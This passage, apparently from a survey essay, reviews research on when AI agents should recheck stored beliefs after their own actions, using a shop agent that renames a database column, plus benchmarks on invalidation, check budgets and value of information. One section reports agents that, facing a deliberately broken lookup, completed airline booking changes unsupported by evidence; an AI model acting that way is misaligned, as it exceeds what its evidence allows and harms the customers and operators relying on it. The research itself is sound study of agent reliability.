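| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| CUPMem, an earlier memory system | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| CUPMem with StateGraph's propagation added | 79.2 | 70.4 | 61.7 |
| The model with the full history and no graph | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| StateGraph without propagation | 71.2 | 38.4 | 17.9 |

StateGraph leads CUPMem by 6.9 points at one step and by 26.0 at three or more. Part of that lead comes simply from following records, since adding propagation to CUPMem halves the longer-range gap. The counterfactual question mainly keeps StateGraph from discarding sound memories. Without it, the share wrongly discarded rises from 5.2% to 19.0%, and without the search for alternative support, the share rises to 21.0%.

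These figures are early evidence. Each column rests on 10 to 15 cases written by the system's own designers, who ran no significance tests. They compared against their own reimplementation of CUPMem and no longer have a record of how many times they ran each system. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately on which kind of dependency each case involved.

The score for the full history seems at odds with Retinraj's study, where redoing everything from all the facts was nearly perfect, but the two studies used different models, scoring and tasks. Retinraj's policies specify exactly how each decision depends on the facts, while in Wang and colleagues' cases the model has to work out the connections from a history that may never mention them. Records probably help most in cases like Wang and colleagues', which are closer to the shop's. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang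 and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. Its method for finding outdated memories gave no consistent benefit when the news explicitly replaced an old fact. When the news only undermined the fact, the method beat the best lower-token alternative by 18.5 to 27.5 points, using about 2.3 times as many tokens.

StateGraph's weakest part is its first step, which proposed only 62.5% of the true dependencies. The counterfactual question can reject a proposed pair but can't add a missing one. Xiong and colleagues make their first scan broad because later checks can remove a false candidate but can't recover an omitted one. In the shop, a text search could serve as such a scan. Searching the scripts for "email" turns up the form, the customer list and the export, along with some comments and unrelated settings that the counterfactual question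 can remove. The export's code contains the name of the file it writes, and searching for that name turns up the newsletter script. If the newsletter script builds the file's name from the date each time it runs, the search will miss it, and the agent will need to have seen the script run to know about the dependency.

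## Does a change that reaches a fact make it false?

The shop's agent followed its records from the renamed column to four facts, and it now checks all of them. The signup form, the nightly export and the newsletter script have stopped working, but the customer list still works. The list's code fetches every column of the customers table and displays the third one, which holds the email addresses, whatever that column is called. Renaming the column therefore didn't break the list, even though the record linking the two was correct.

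So a change can reach a fact without *invalidating* the agent's belief about it, that is, without making a true belief false. The records don't show which of the reached beliefs a change has invalidated, because an entry such as "the customer list reads the column" leaves out which property of the column matters. If somebody inserted a new column ahead of the third one, the list would show the wrong data, but the signup form would still work because it finds its column by name. The agent could also record that the form relies on the column's name and the list on its position. Even then, changing "email" to "Email" would reach the form but leave it working if the database ignores capitals.

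### Why a safe selection is too large

Software testers have studied this gap for decades. A passing test supports a belief about the program, for instance that a certain input gives a certain output. *Regression test selection* means choosing which existing tests to rerun after the program changes. Rothermel and Harrold's *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997) defines a selection as safe if it includes every existing test that can reveal a fault in the new version.

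Their algorithm first records which tests go from each statement to the next. It then walks through the old and new programs together from the beginning, and wherever the next statements differ, it selects every test that took that step. In one example, a procedure that averages the numbers in a file has three tests, which use an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. Only the second test runs the error statement, so the algorithm selects just that test if the error statement changes, but all three if the first statement changes.

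The algorithm compares statements by their text, so it would also select all three tests if the first statement were rewritten in an equivalent form, and all three would pass. Rothermel and Harrold point out that identifying exactly the tests that a change makes fail is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every program. A selector that must never miss a failing test therefore has to include some that will pass.

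Coarse records make the selection even larger. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, describe selectors for Python that record dependencies between whole files. These rerun a test that uses one class whenever someone edits a different class in the same file. Importing part of a Python package also runs setup code from the packages around it, so a test can seem to depend on a lot of code it never uses. Their own system, NameRTS, follows the names that appear in a test to the functions and classes those names could refer to. Over 500 commits (saved sets of changes) in ten projects, it skipped about 70% of test files on average and still selected every affected test for 99.6% of the commits. But "affected" here means that the test ran some changed code, so the 99.6% measures how well NameRTS predicts which tests a change reaches, not which test results it changes.

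Most tests that a change reaches still pass. In early 2016, Google's testing system selected tests by following dependencies from the changed files. Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, found that for an average change, 99 tests passed for every one that failed. Of the 5.5 million tests that changes reached in a month, 1.23% caught a real breakage or repair at any point.

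### Asking about each belief

If few of the beliefs a change reaches are false, an agent could save a lot of checking by working out which ones. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, tested whether language models can do this for claims about Python libraries. Each claim is that a particular test passes, which was true before a commit and is false if the test fails afterwards. To determine this, Anand ran each test ten times before the commit and ten times after, and discarded any test whose results varied within either set of runs.

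To collect claims that had become false, Anand first looked for tests that passed before a commit, weren't edited by it, and failed after it, but found none among 1,005 claims. Well-run projects test every commit automatically and reject any that leaves a test failing, so a programmer who changes a library's behaviour has to update the test in the same commit. Anand therefore ran the old tests against the new code and found that 184 of 10,369 claims (1.8%) had become false.

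The main comparison used 604 claims from 17 libraries that Anand had not looked at while designing the methods. Of these claims, 151 were false, a much higher share than in the full collection. In the table, precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. The model is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cheapest one tested. testmon is a plug-in for a Python testing tool. It records the code each test executes and compares the records with later changes, according to Test & Code's *pytest-testmon* (2020).

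| Method | Precision | Recall | Claims flagged | Precision if 1.8% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.25 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.018 |
| Flag a claim if a file its test imports has changed | 0.21 | 0.30 | 36% | 0.014 |
| Flag a claim if the definition of something it mentions has changed | 0.39 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.033 |
| testmon | 0.41 | 0.87 | 52% | 0.037 |
| Ask the model whether the commit preserves behaviour | 0.29 | 0.69 | 59% | 0.022 |
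| Ask the model whether this claim still holds | 0.79 | 0.72 | 22% | 0.174 |

testmon caught 131 of the false claims and flagged 185 true ones with them. The model that judged claims one at a time caught 108 and flagged only 28 true ones. testmon had a verdict for just 80% of the claims, and Anand counted the others as unflagged. Among the claims it did track, it missed no false ones, but its precision was still 0.41. So even when the records of what a commit reaches are complete, more than half of the claims they pick out are still true.

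Asking whether the commit preserves behaviour did little better than flagging every claim. In one case from the benchmark, a commit removes an argument check from a function called nth_combination, and the claim is about a different function, all_equal. The correct answer is that the commit changes behaviour, but the claim about all_equal still holds. The benchmark has about 55 claims per commit, and the behaviour question has only one answer per commit, so even a perfect answer would flag all of a commit's claims or none of them.

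One might suspect that the claim-by-claim method won only because its model had seen the claim. As a control, Anand showed a model both the claim and the commit but still asked about the commit. Precision barely moved, for the cheapest model or for the most expensive one, Claude Opus 5:

| What the model saw | What it judged | Precision, Flash-Lite | Precision, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit | Whether the commit preserves behaviour | 0.291 | 0.309 |
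| The commit and the claim | Whether the commit preserves behaviour | 0.301 | 0.325 |
| The commit and the claim | Whether the claim still holds | 0.794 | 0.974 |

The control's prompt told the model to judge the commit and not the test, so it is not surprising that adding the claim made so little difference. But the control does show that the right evidence isn't enough if the model is asked the wrong question. Five models, whose prices differed by a factor of about 40, all had precision between 0.29 and 0.33 on the behaviour question.

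### When false beliefs are rare

The last column of the first table is closer to what an agent would face in practice. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 beliefs and a change makes 178 of them false. If the error rates from the benchmark carried over, the claim-by-claim method would flag about 730 beliefs to recheck, of which 127, or about one in six, would be false. testmon would flag about 4,170, of which 154 would be false. Both methods are less precise here than on the benchmark because true beliefs outnumber false ones by 55 to 1.

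Even 1.8% is probably too high for ordinary commits. To find enough false claims, Anand looked first at commits that deleted many lines from tests, which raised the share of false claims from 0.36% to 2.0%. I calculate that the claim-by-claim method's precision would be about 0.04 at 0.36%. A memory system that deleted whatever the method flagged would then delete mostly true claims, while an agent that rechecked the flagged claims would only make unnecessary checks.

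Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, give another sign that false beliefs are uncommon. They checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, taken from instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, and estimate that 2.2% are really wrong. This is the share that were wrong at one moment, not the rate at which changes make statements false. The files also contained 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which, and 18% of those were already broken when they were written. An agent that rechecks a belief only after a change would never find those, because nothing has changed since.

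Anand's claims are exact, but an agent's notes usually aren't, so Anand also had a model rewrite every claim as a sentence or two of prose. Precision fell to 0.71 and recall to 0.67, but the method still did far better than any that ignored the claim. It also flagged nothing when Anand paired claims with unrelated commits. But two libraries supplied 84 of the 151 false claims, and the benchmark barely tests renaming, which only one of the 604 claims involved. The claim-by-claim question should catch renaming easily, because a model can see the old name in the claim, but the behaviour question should struggle with it, because a pure renaming preserves behaviour.

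### When the new evidence is out of sight

Anand's models had to answer that a claim held or that it didn't. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) adds a third answer for cases where neither is justified. The system stores each claim with a digest, a short code computed from the exact content that supported it. If the content changes, so does the digest, and the system withdraws the claim until someone checks it again. If the content has changed and the agent can't get the new version, the claim becomes *unprovable*.

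In the EA-Graph example, a file lists a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80. An agent has checked a claim about one function that uses the base rate and a claim about another that uses the VIP rate. A new version of the file has the same base rate but no VIP rate. A system that tracks whole files would withdraw both claims. EA-Graph keeps the first and marks the second as unprovable, because the new VIP rate is unknown. It leaves 0.80 in the program because losing the evidence for a value doesn't justify deleting it.

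Hsu and colleagues tested this on seven artificial programs, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had verified against a reference copy. The reference then changed, with a few parts withheld, and the agent had to classify each behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable. About 17 of the 96 needed attention, but about 88 used a file in which something had changed. The score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1:

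| Model | With EA-Graph's records | With prose notes | With no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (median) | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (median) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The records helped the smaller model in all seven programs. The larger model could usually reconstruct the same information itself, and the differences in its results were too small and too few to be significant. Neither model invented content for the withheld parts in any of the 42 sessions. In one session, Haiku got the correct list of doubtful behaviours from EA-Graph but dismissed most of them after further reasoning, and caught only 22%.

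The wording of the question also affected the scores. In an early version of the task, Hsu and colleagues asked the models which behaviours were affected by "something they depend on". In some sessions the models answered for whole files, and at that level almost everything counts as affected. The researchers then told the models to judge each behaviour by the specific values and logic it uses, and the median score with EA-Graph's records rose from 0.67 to 1.000.

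In these results, a behaviour counted as affected if a value or piece of logic it uses had changed. EA-Graph therefore narrows what a change reaches to single table entries, but it doesn't determine whether the new entry makes the claim false. The changes also came from a new version of the reference, not from the agent's own actions.

### What the claim-by-claim question misses

Together, these results suggest a procedure. The agent uses its dependency records to choose candidates, then asks of each candidate belief whether this particular change makes it false, and looks at the world when reasoning can't settle the answer. In the shop, it would go like this:

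- The signup form selects "email" by name, so the agent can conclude that it has stopped working.
- The customer list takes the third column, so the agent can keep its belief. If it had never seen the list's code, it would have to open the list and look.
- The export selects "email" by name, so it has stopped working too.
- The newsletter script never mentions the column. If the agent asks only whether the renaming breaks the script, the natural answer is no. It has to ask whether the script works now that the export doesn't.

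The last case means the agent should start near the change and use each verdict to answer the next question, as StateGraph does. But one mistake can then lead to others. If the agent wrongly decides that the export still works, it will have no reason to doubt the script.

Mistakes of that kind are common. The claim-by-claim method missed 43 of the 151 false claims, or 28%. Choosing candidates first can't reduce that number, and might increase it, because it only removes claims from consideration. testmon missed 20 false claims, and if the model had caught all of those, asking it only about testmon's candidates would raise the misses from 43 to 63, or 42%. But testmon had no verdict for any of the 20 claims it missed. An agent can avoid this loss by treating beliefs with no recorded dependencies as candidates, and skipping only beliefs whose recorded dependencies the change doesn't reach.

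A better model doesn't catch much of the missed 28% either. Opus 5 flagged 19% of the claims with a precision of 0.974, which implies that it caught about 74% of the false ones, against 72% for the cheapest model, and it raised fewer false alarms. A likely reason for the misses is that the models were given only the test and the changed code, and the connection between them sometimes runs through other code. The share missed varies between libraries. In a smaller set of later commits with 22 false claims, Flash-Lite caught 21 and Opus 5 caught all of them.

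The agent could catch the remaining false beliefs by looking, but only if it checks claims it thinks are probably true. Anand's prompt didn't let the model answer that it couldn't tell, though it did instruct the model to flag any claim that could plausibly fail. Allowing that third answer would get some of the 43 checked, but not those the model was confident about. To catch these, the agent has to go back to the records and recheck everything the change reaches, as testmon does. This leaves 13% of the false claims unnoticed but means rechecking 52% of all claims instead of 22%. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed failure would do to the shop. The agent could also recheck everything reached when the stakes are high and only what the model flags when they are low.

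Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested rechecking everything a change reaches. The REVAL system tracks whether faults that a code reviewer reported are still fixed, and reruns a check only when something the check depends on has changed. On artificial program histories, its verdicts matched those from rerunning every check each time in all 6,420 comparisons, with 34% fewer runs.

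REVAL still classified as fixed about 11% of the faults that were present, because the checks were too weak. In Alenezi's example, a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, and the reviewer noticed that it accepts −3. A check that tries only −3 will pass as soon as the function rejects negative numbers, even if it still accepts zero. The shop's agent could make the same mistake with the newsletter script. If the export's last good file is still in its folder, the script may run without an error and send the newsletter to an old list of customers. To find the fault, the agent would have to check that somebody who signed up today is on the list.

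## When is a check worth its cost?

How much harm a missed failure would do is one of three quantities that decide whether a fact deserves a recheck. The other two are the chance that the action changed the fact and the cost of looking. Write p for the chance, L for the loss the agent avoids by finding out now, and c for the cost of the check. An agent that doesn't look loses p × L on average, and an agent that looks pays c and avoids that loss. So it should check when

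p × L > c

L is only the damage that finding the problem now would prevent. If the nightly export is going to fail and nobody can fix it before morning, finding out this afternoon saves nothing, so L is zero. L is also zero for the signup form if the agent is about to rewrite the form anyway.

Suppose the shop's agent has renamed the column, has no further steps planned, and hasn't read the code that uses the column. It has rough estimates for four of its nine facts. With invented numbers, in dollars:

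| Fact | p | L | c | p × L | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signup form works | 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Backups work | 0.01 | 2,000 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Nightly export works | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Orders report works | 0.02 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

A renamed column would stop the backups only if the backup program uses a fixed list of column names, which is unlikely. But the shop probably wouldn't discover that the backups had stopped until the day it lost its data, so L is large. By the rule, the agent should check the first three facts but not the orders report.

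A *verification budget* limits the number or cost of the checks an agent can make. If the agent can make two checks, it should choose the form and the backups, which together gain 56. If it went by probability alone, it would choose the form and the export and gain 48. An unlikely but costly change can therefore be more worth checking than a likely but cheap one. If the limit is instead $7, the agent can't afford both the form and the backups, which cost $9, and the best pair is the form and the export.

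### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the agent knows p, that a check always gives the right answer, and that the facts are independent of one another.

The agent rarely knows p exactly, but it needs to know only whether p is above c / L. For the form, the export and the orders report, that threshold is 0.1. The agent could put p for the form at 0.3 when it is really 0.9 and still make the right choice. For the backups the threshold is 0.002, so the agent has to tell a chance of one in 100 from a chance of one in 1,000. It will seldom have seen enough renamed columns to do that, so the rule is least dependable for rare failures with the largest losses.

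Dependency records can help estimate p, the probability that a belief is now false, because a fact they reach is more likely to have changed than one they don't. Anand's results suggest that if a change makes 1.8% of beliefs false, p is about 0.04 for a belief that testmon flags, so checking it is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 27 times the cost of the check. For a belief that a model flags when asked about that claim, p is about 0.17 and the loss must be more than about 6 times the cost. For one that the model leaves unflagged, p is about 0.005 and the loss must be more than about 180 times the cost.

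Checks also make mistakes. Suppose a check catches a fraction d of the faults, raises a false alarm with probability f when nothing is wrong, and each false alarm wastes F dollars of work. It is then worth making when

d × p × L − f × (1 − p) × F > c

A check of the backups might catch half the faults, give a false alarm one time in ten, and waste $100 with each false alarm. The left-hand side is then 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, far below the cost of 4, so this check isn't worth making, even though a perfect one was. Because broken backups are so rare, only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

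Facts can depend on each other. The newsletter script fails whenever the export does, so if the agent finds that the export is broken, the script is almost certainly broken too. If the export works, the script probably does as well. An agent that calculated p × L for all its facts at the start and worked down the list would use two checks to get much the same information. It should revise its estimates after every check.

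### Information that can change a decision

The rule is a simple case of *information value theory*, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out in 1966. The theory's central idea is that information is worth something only if it could change what somebody does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to agents that act on stored facts. It points out that it is a mistake to score a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the action the agent has in mind, because that score is never positive.

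Suppose the agent is about to send an advertisement that links to the signup form. The form has a 0.9 chance of being broken, and advertising a broken form loses $50, so the expected loss is $45. If the agent tests the form but sends the advertisement whatever the result, the expected loss is still $45, plus the cost of the test.

The test helps only if the agent would hold back the advertisement on finding a fault. Say that holding it back costs $10 and testing costs $5. The agent has three options:

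- Sending without a test costs 50 × p on average.
- Holding back without a test costs 10.
- Testing, and sending only if the form works, costs 5 + 10 × p.

At p = 0.9 these come to $45, $10 and $14, so the agent should hold back the advertisement without testing anything. Testing is the cheapest option only when p is between 1/8 and 1/2. The rule p × L > c leaves out the upper limit because it compares checking only with carrying on as if all were well. That comparison is enough for the form, which the agent has to open to repair, but not for cases where the agent can act on its suspicion without checking.

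In *TwinCheck*, Dai and Huang (2026) describe a check that never changed a decision. Their system uses fixed rules to spot a doubtful tool call and build a replacement, then has a language model compare the two calls. Over 3,665 recorded decisions, the system built 71 replacements and the model approved every one. The system would have acted the same way without the model, and each comparison took about nine seconds and 3,500 tokens. All but one of the replacements corrected the same mistake, in which an agent controlling a car let go of the brake pedal. The check showed some value in a later exploratory test with more varied replacements, where one version rejected all ten that would have turned a success into a failure, but also seven of the 16 that would have rescued a failed task.

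The size of the possible loss matters too. In Wang and colleagues' main example, an agent has stored a customer's shipping address 60 days ago and is about to send either some routine printed documents or something valuable. Everything it knows about the address is the same in both cases, but the right decision may differ. Suppose the address has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, not sending the parcel costs $10, and asking the customer costs $1 and gets a correct answer nine times out of ten. The expected costs are:

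| Loss if the address is wrong | Send without asking | Ask first | Don't send | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2 | $3 | $10 | Send |
| $200 | $20 | $4.80 | $10 | Ask |
| $2,000 | $200 | $11 | $10 | Don't send |

In the last row, the agent refuses without asking because it would refuse even if the customer confirmed the address. After confirmation, there is still a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong, so the expected loss from sending is about $24 (1.2% of $2,000), more than the $10 cost of not sending. Wang and colleagues prove that for any imperfect check, there is a loss above which the agent should refuse without checking. A perfect check is worthwhile however large the loss, as long as it costs less than the agent expects to save by avoiding needless refusals (here, $9).

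### Several checks in a row

Judging checks one at a time can also make useful checks look worthless. Suppose a newsletter is fit to send only if the exported file is up to date and the newsletter's links work. Each has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, independently of the other. Sending a bad newsletter loses $100, not sending one costs $20, and each check costs $2. With no checks, sending would lose $51 on average, so the agent doesn't send. If it checks only the file and finds it up to date, sending would still lose $30 on average, so it still doesn't send. The same is true if it checks only the links. But if it checks the file, then checks the links if the file is up to date, and sends only if both are fine, its average cost falls from $20 to $13.60, including the checks.

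To allow for this, Wang and colleagues define the value of a situation in terms of the situations that a check could lead to. Let b stand for the agent's present beliefs and B for what remains of its budget. The lowest expected cost is then

V(b, B) = the smaller of: the cost of deciding now; and the lowest value, over all affordable checks q, of c(q) + the average of V(b′, B − c(q))

where b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing the result of q. The agent keeps checking as long as the second quantity is smaller. Computing this exactly takes too long when there are many checks, so their system, AMV-Guard, looks one check ahead, and if no single check seems worthwhile it looks for a useful pair. In one test, looking for pairs made a large difference. Without it, the system let through only 17% of the actions that were in fact safe, and with it, all of them.

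Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, includes a similar problem with *costly observations*. Each observation has a cost, so at every step the agent chooses both what to do and whether to look at its surroundings. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' formula, the state keeps changing between observations, so the agent's uncertainty grows. Suppose each action by the shop's agent has a 1% chance of breaking the signup form, with L at 50 and c at 5 as before. A single action doesn't justify a check, because p × L is only 0.5. After 11 unchecked actions, p has passed 0.1, so p × L exceeds c and the check is worth making.

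Waiting can also reduce the number of checks. If the agent makes five changes to the customers table in an afternoon and nobody uses the form until the evening, it can check the form once at the end instead of after each change. But if the form is broken, the agent won't know which change broke it.

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments where agents use tools such as contacts and messages. In the first, ToolSandbox, they let an agent store facts, altered some of them without telling it, and froze the first action it proposed based on its memory. The table gives the average cost of checks per case, in each environment's units, and "harmful" means that a policy let through an action whose loss exceeded a set limit.

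| Policy | ToolSandbox: harmful | ToolSandbox: cost of checks | ToolSandbox: tasks done | AppWorld: harmful | AppWorld: cost of checks | AppWorld: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| Static version of AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

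In AppWorld, checking everything cut the agent's success rate to less than a third of its rate with no checks, and still let through some harmful actions. AMV-Guard used fewer resources than the static version in both environments, by 33.9% and 21.3%. It let through no harmful actions in ToolSandbox, but it carried out an action in only 44% of cases there, compared with 63% for checking everything. In AppWorld, it also completed slightly fewer tasks than the static version, although with 200 episodes per method that difference could be chance.

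In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence fixed and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. This pattern is consistent with the theory, but the system was given the losses, which came from the simulator and from training cases. A real shop would have to supply its own. Hidden alterations, rather than the agent's earlier actions, had made the stored facts false, so the experiment does not show how well an agent estimates p for the effects of its own actions.

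### Rules of thumb

Few agents have numbers for p, L and c, so designers use rules of thumb instead. A common one is to check only after a *mutating action*, one that changes the environment instead of just reading it. This is sound for changes the agent makes itself, because an action that really only reads leaves p at zero. It also saves a lot of checking. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that mutating actions made up only 14–18% of the steps taken by agents doing customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop.

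Those steps accounted for most of the failures. Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a successful one and separately counted how many more or fewer mutating and read-only actions it contained. For three models in both settings, one extra or missing mutating action multiplied the odds of success by between 0.04 and 0.45, which would lower a 75% chance of success to between 11% and 57%. For read-only actions, the factor was between 0.81 and 0.99, which would leave the same chance at 71% or more. The count is crude, because an agent that cancels the wrong booking has still made the correct number of changes. The result for mutating actions is also not very surprising, because the tasks consist of making the right changes.

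SABER puts its check before the action. A second model describes the proposed change in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the rules that apply and trims old material from its input. With all three measures, the model Qwen3-Thinking improved its success rate by 28% in relative terms on the airline tasks and by 11% on the shop tasks. Confirmation catches changes that the user doesn't want, such as cancelling a flight because the ticket doesn't allow changes. It would not have saved the signup form, because the shop's owner wanted the column renamed and would have said yes.

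Another rule, to check irreversible effects first, is good advice before an action, when the agent can still decline. Afterwards it needs some care, because L is the loss the agent can still avoid. If the agent has emailed every customer by mistake, confirming that the emails went out won't bring them back. The agent should first check the effects that it can still undo but soon won't be able to. If the shop keeps each backup for seven days and the renaming has stopped new ones, the agent has a week before the last good copy disappears.

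Tang and Zhan's *Verify What Matters* (2026), as Dai and Huang describe it, gives priority to checks where the estimated downstream harm is high. This amounts to ranking by L. *Safe Under Budget?* tested the effect of a tight budget on such checks, using a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on websites that ran locally and behaved the same way every time. The tasks involved policies to follow, ambiguous requests, or facts to verify before acting. With too few checks available, the agent sometimes completed a task without the required evidence, most clearly when its budget let it act but not inspect everything relevant to safety. A gate that blocked any action with side effects until the agent had the evidence reduced these unsafe completions, but under tight budgets it often blocked actions unnecessarily.

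If steps can be undone, an agent can keep working while a check runs. *Sherlock*, a system by Ro, Qiu and colleagues for chains of language-model calls, starts the next steps while the last one is still being checked, and goes back to the last verified result if the check fails. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for the check. Sherlock also checks only the steps whose errors did the most damage in tests, which raised accuracy by 18.3% over no checking and cost 26.0% less than choosing the checks by a search method. A step that emails customers has to wait for the check because it can't be undone.

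Shared resources deserve priority because one check on them protects several things. Suppose the web server has a 0.01 chance of having stopped, a check costs $1, and each thing that relies on the server would lose $50 if it had stopped. If only the signup form relies on the server, p × L is $0.50, so the check isn't worthwhile. It rises to $1.50, more than the check costs, if the customer list and the orders report rely on the server too. But checking a shared resource doesn't always show whether the things that rely on it still work. The agent can read the column's new name back from the database and find it correct while the form that reads the old name is broken.

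An unclear result is a reason to check because it raises p. The chance that the column still has its old name may be 0.01 if the renaming command reports success, but 0.5 if it times out. If L is $50 and reading the name back costs $1, the check is worthwhile only after the timeout. Agents don't always respond to such signals. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes a test that deliberately breaks a lookup an airline agent needs before changing a booking. Agents that tried to work around the fault sometimes finished the task with changes that nothing they had seen supported. Requiring a fresh check, stopping, and handing over to a person each reduced such changes but made the agent less independent.

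This rule is weak because many failures give no signal. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes a clean failure, where the action has no effect and the agent is told so, from a silent failure, where the action has an effect other than the intended one. After a silent failure, nothing prompts the agent to recover. The broken signup form gives no signal either, because the renaming itself succeeded.

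### One check for a thousand facts

All these rules require some idea of what the action might have affected. A quick check that covers many facts at once requires much less of this knowledge. For example, renaming a column shouldn't add or remove customers, so the row count of the customers table should stay the same. A *checksum*, like EA-Graph's digests, is a code that almost any change to the data alters, so comparing checksums is stricter than comparing row counts.

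Suppose the shop has 1,000 stored facts, each with a one in 2,000 chance of having changed, and that finding a change would save $50. Then p × L is 2.5 cents per fact, so a $1 check isn't worthwhile. Checking every fact would cost $1,000 and save $25 on average. Now suppose that before acting, the agent took checksums of the whole set and of its successive halves, and that each comparison with a new checksum costs $2. If the checksums for the whole set differ, the agent can repeatedly halve the data, following the half that differs, and find the changed fact in about ten more comparisons. On average there is half a changed fact to find, so the search adds about $10, for a total of $12 to save $25. This method also catches changes that nobody predicted, because the agent doesn't have to guess which fact changed.

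*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) studies a general form of this arrangement, in which a quick screen covers many records and a careful check follows up on at most a few. The screen can be inexact as long as it directs the careful checks better than chance would.

An aggregate check can detect only changes that affect what it measures. If a script blanks out every customer's phone number, the row count stays the same. A checksum would change, but it would also change if a customer had signed up in the meantime, so it can't separate unwanted changes from ordinary ones. Neither check would reveal the broken signup form, because the form's code is identical before and after the renaming and fails only because something else has changed. To detect that without much work, the agent needs a total that reflects how the shop is working, such as the number of signups per hour or the number of rows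 in tonight's export. Those totals are available only after the damage has begun.

Some checks take so little compute that the agent hardly has to decide whether to run them. *VReAct* (2026) proposes a few hundred lines of ordinary code that run fixed checks without calling a language model, and argues that such a layer should be standard because it is free to run. This follows from the rule, since almost any p × L is large enough when c is near zero. However, the claim covers only one kind of short task and one class of model, and someone still has to devise and write the checks.

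### How language models spend two checks

An agent with no numbers and no rule of thumb must judge for itself what to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested that judgement by allowing a fixed number of lookups. In the main scenario, an agent that manages a business's growth inherits six one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from, and may look up two of the records. One memory states that a targeted discount did harm and that nobody should use it again. In half of the cases, a later record has withdrawn that prohibition, but the memory still contains it. After the agent reads its two records, a competitor cuts prices again and the agent picks one of five actions. The discount is the tempting choice, and it is the right one if the prohibition no longer holds.

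In 1,800 runs, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked up the record behind the prohibition 20.1% of the time, although choosing two memories at random would have reached it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the memory, the models looked up its record 66.9% of the time. Models seem to check a memory less when it reads like a settled rule.

When the prohibition was out of date and the models chose their own checks, they followed it anyway in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two records the agent had requested with the record behind the prohibition, keeping the budget the same. Decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points. So the models could use the correction but seldom looked it up. When choosing their own checks, they requested that record in 32 runs and decided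 correctly in all of them, but they decided correctly in only two of the other 118. When the prohibition still held, supplying its record made almost no difference to the decisions, as information value theory would predict.

The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the prohibition in most runs of the main experiment, so it had little to gain. Ten more models from other companies' ranges, most of them with openly available weights, showed a gain of 62 points on average. The budget mattered a great deal as well:

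| Records the agent may look up, out of six | Runs in which it chose the decisive one | Share expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

So the models do consider the prohibition, but they rank it too low to be covered when they have only two checks, which is as bad as not ranking it.

The intervention relied on Nakayashiki knowing which memory was decisive, which an agent wouldn't know. A later experiment tried instructions an agent could use, in a different store where three of the memories stated prohibitions and one was out of date. The best instruction was a single sentence telling the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions it is considering. With two checks, this raised the number of correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150, a gain of 89.3 percentage points. Supplying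 the decisive record directly gained 88.7 points in the same store. A sentence of the same form telling the agent to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing.

Nakayashiki also tried showing the agent the date of the latest record behind each memory. Three of the six memories were based on a record that had since been superseded by a newer one, so the dates were a fair clue to p. They didn't measurably help the models find the decisive memory (the estimate was 4 points worse, though the margin of error included a small benefit). A date shows that a source has changed but not whether the change matters to the decision. The sentence about limits gives no clue to which memory is out of date, but it directs the agent to where a mistake would matter most, since being wrong about a prohibition on the tempting action would change what the agent does.

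That is also the main reason to be cautious about the size of the gain. Nakayashiki wrote the scenario so that the outdated memory was a prohibition on the tempting action, and in the two-check test the agent had to pick two of only three prohibitions. Other people's records, not the agent's own actions, had made this prohibition false. The experiments also don't show how often prohibitions go out of date in practice. In the shop, where the renaming broke the export but changed none of the written policies, an agent following the same sentence would use both checks on policies.

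## How well do language models predict what an action changes?

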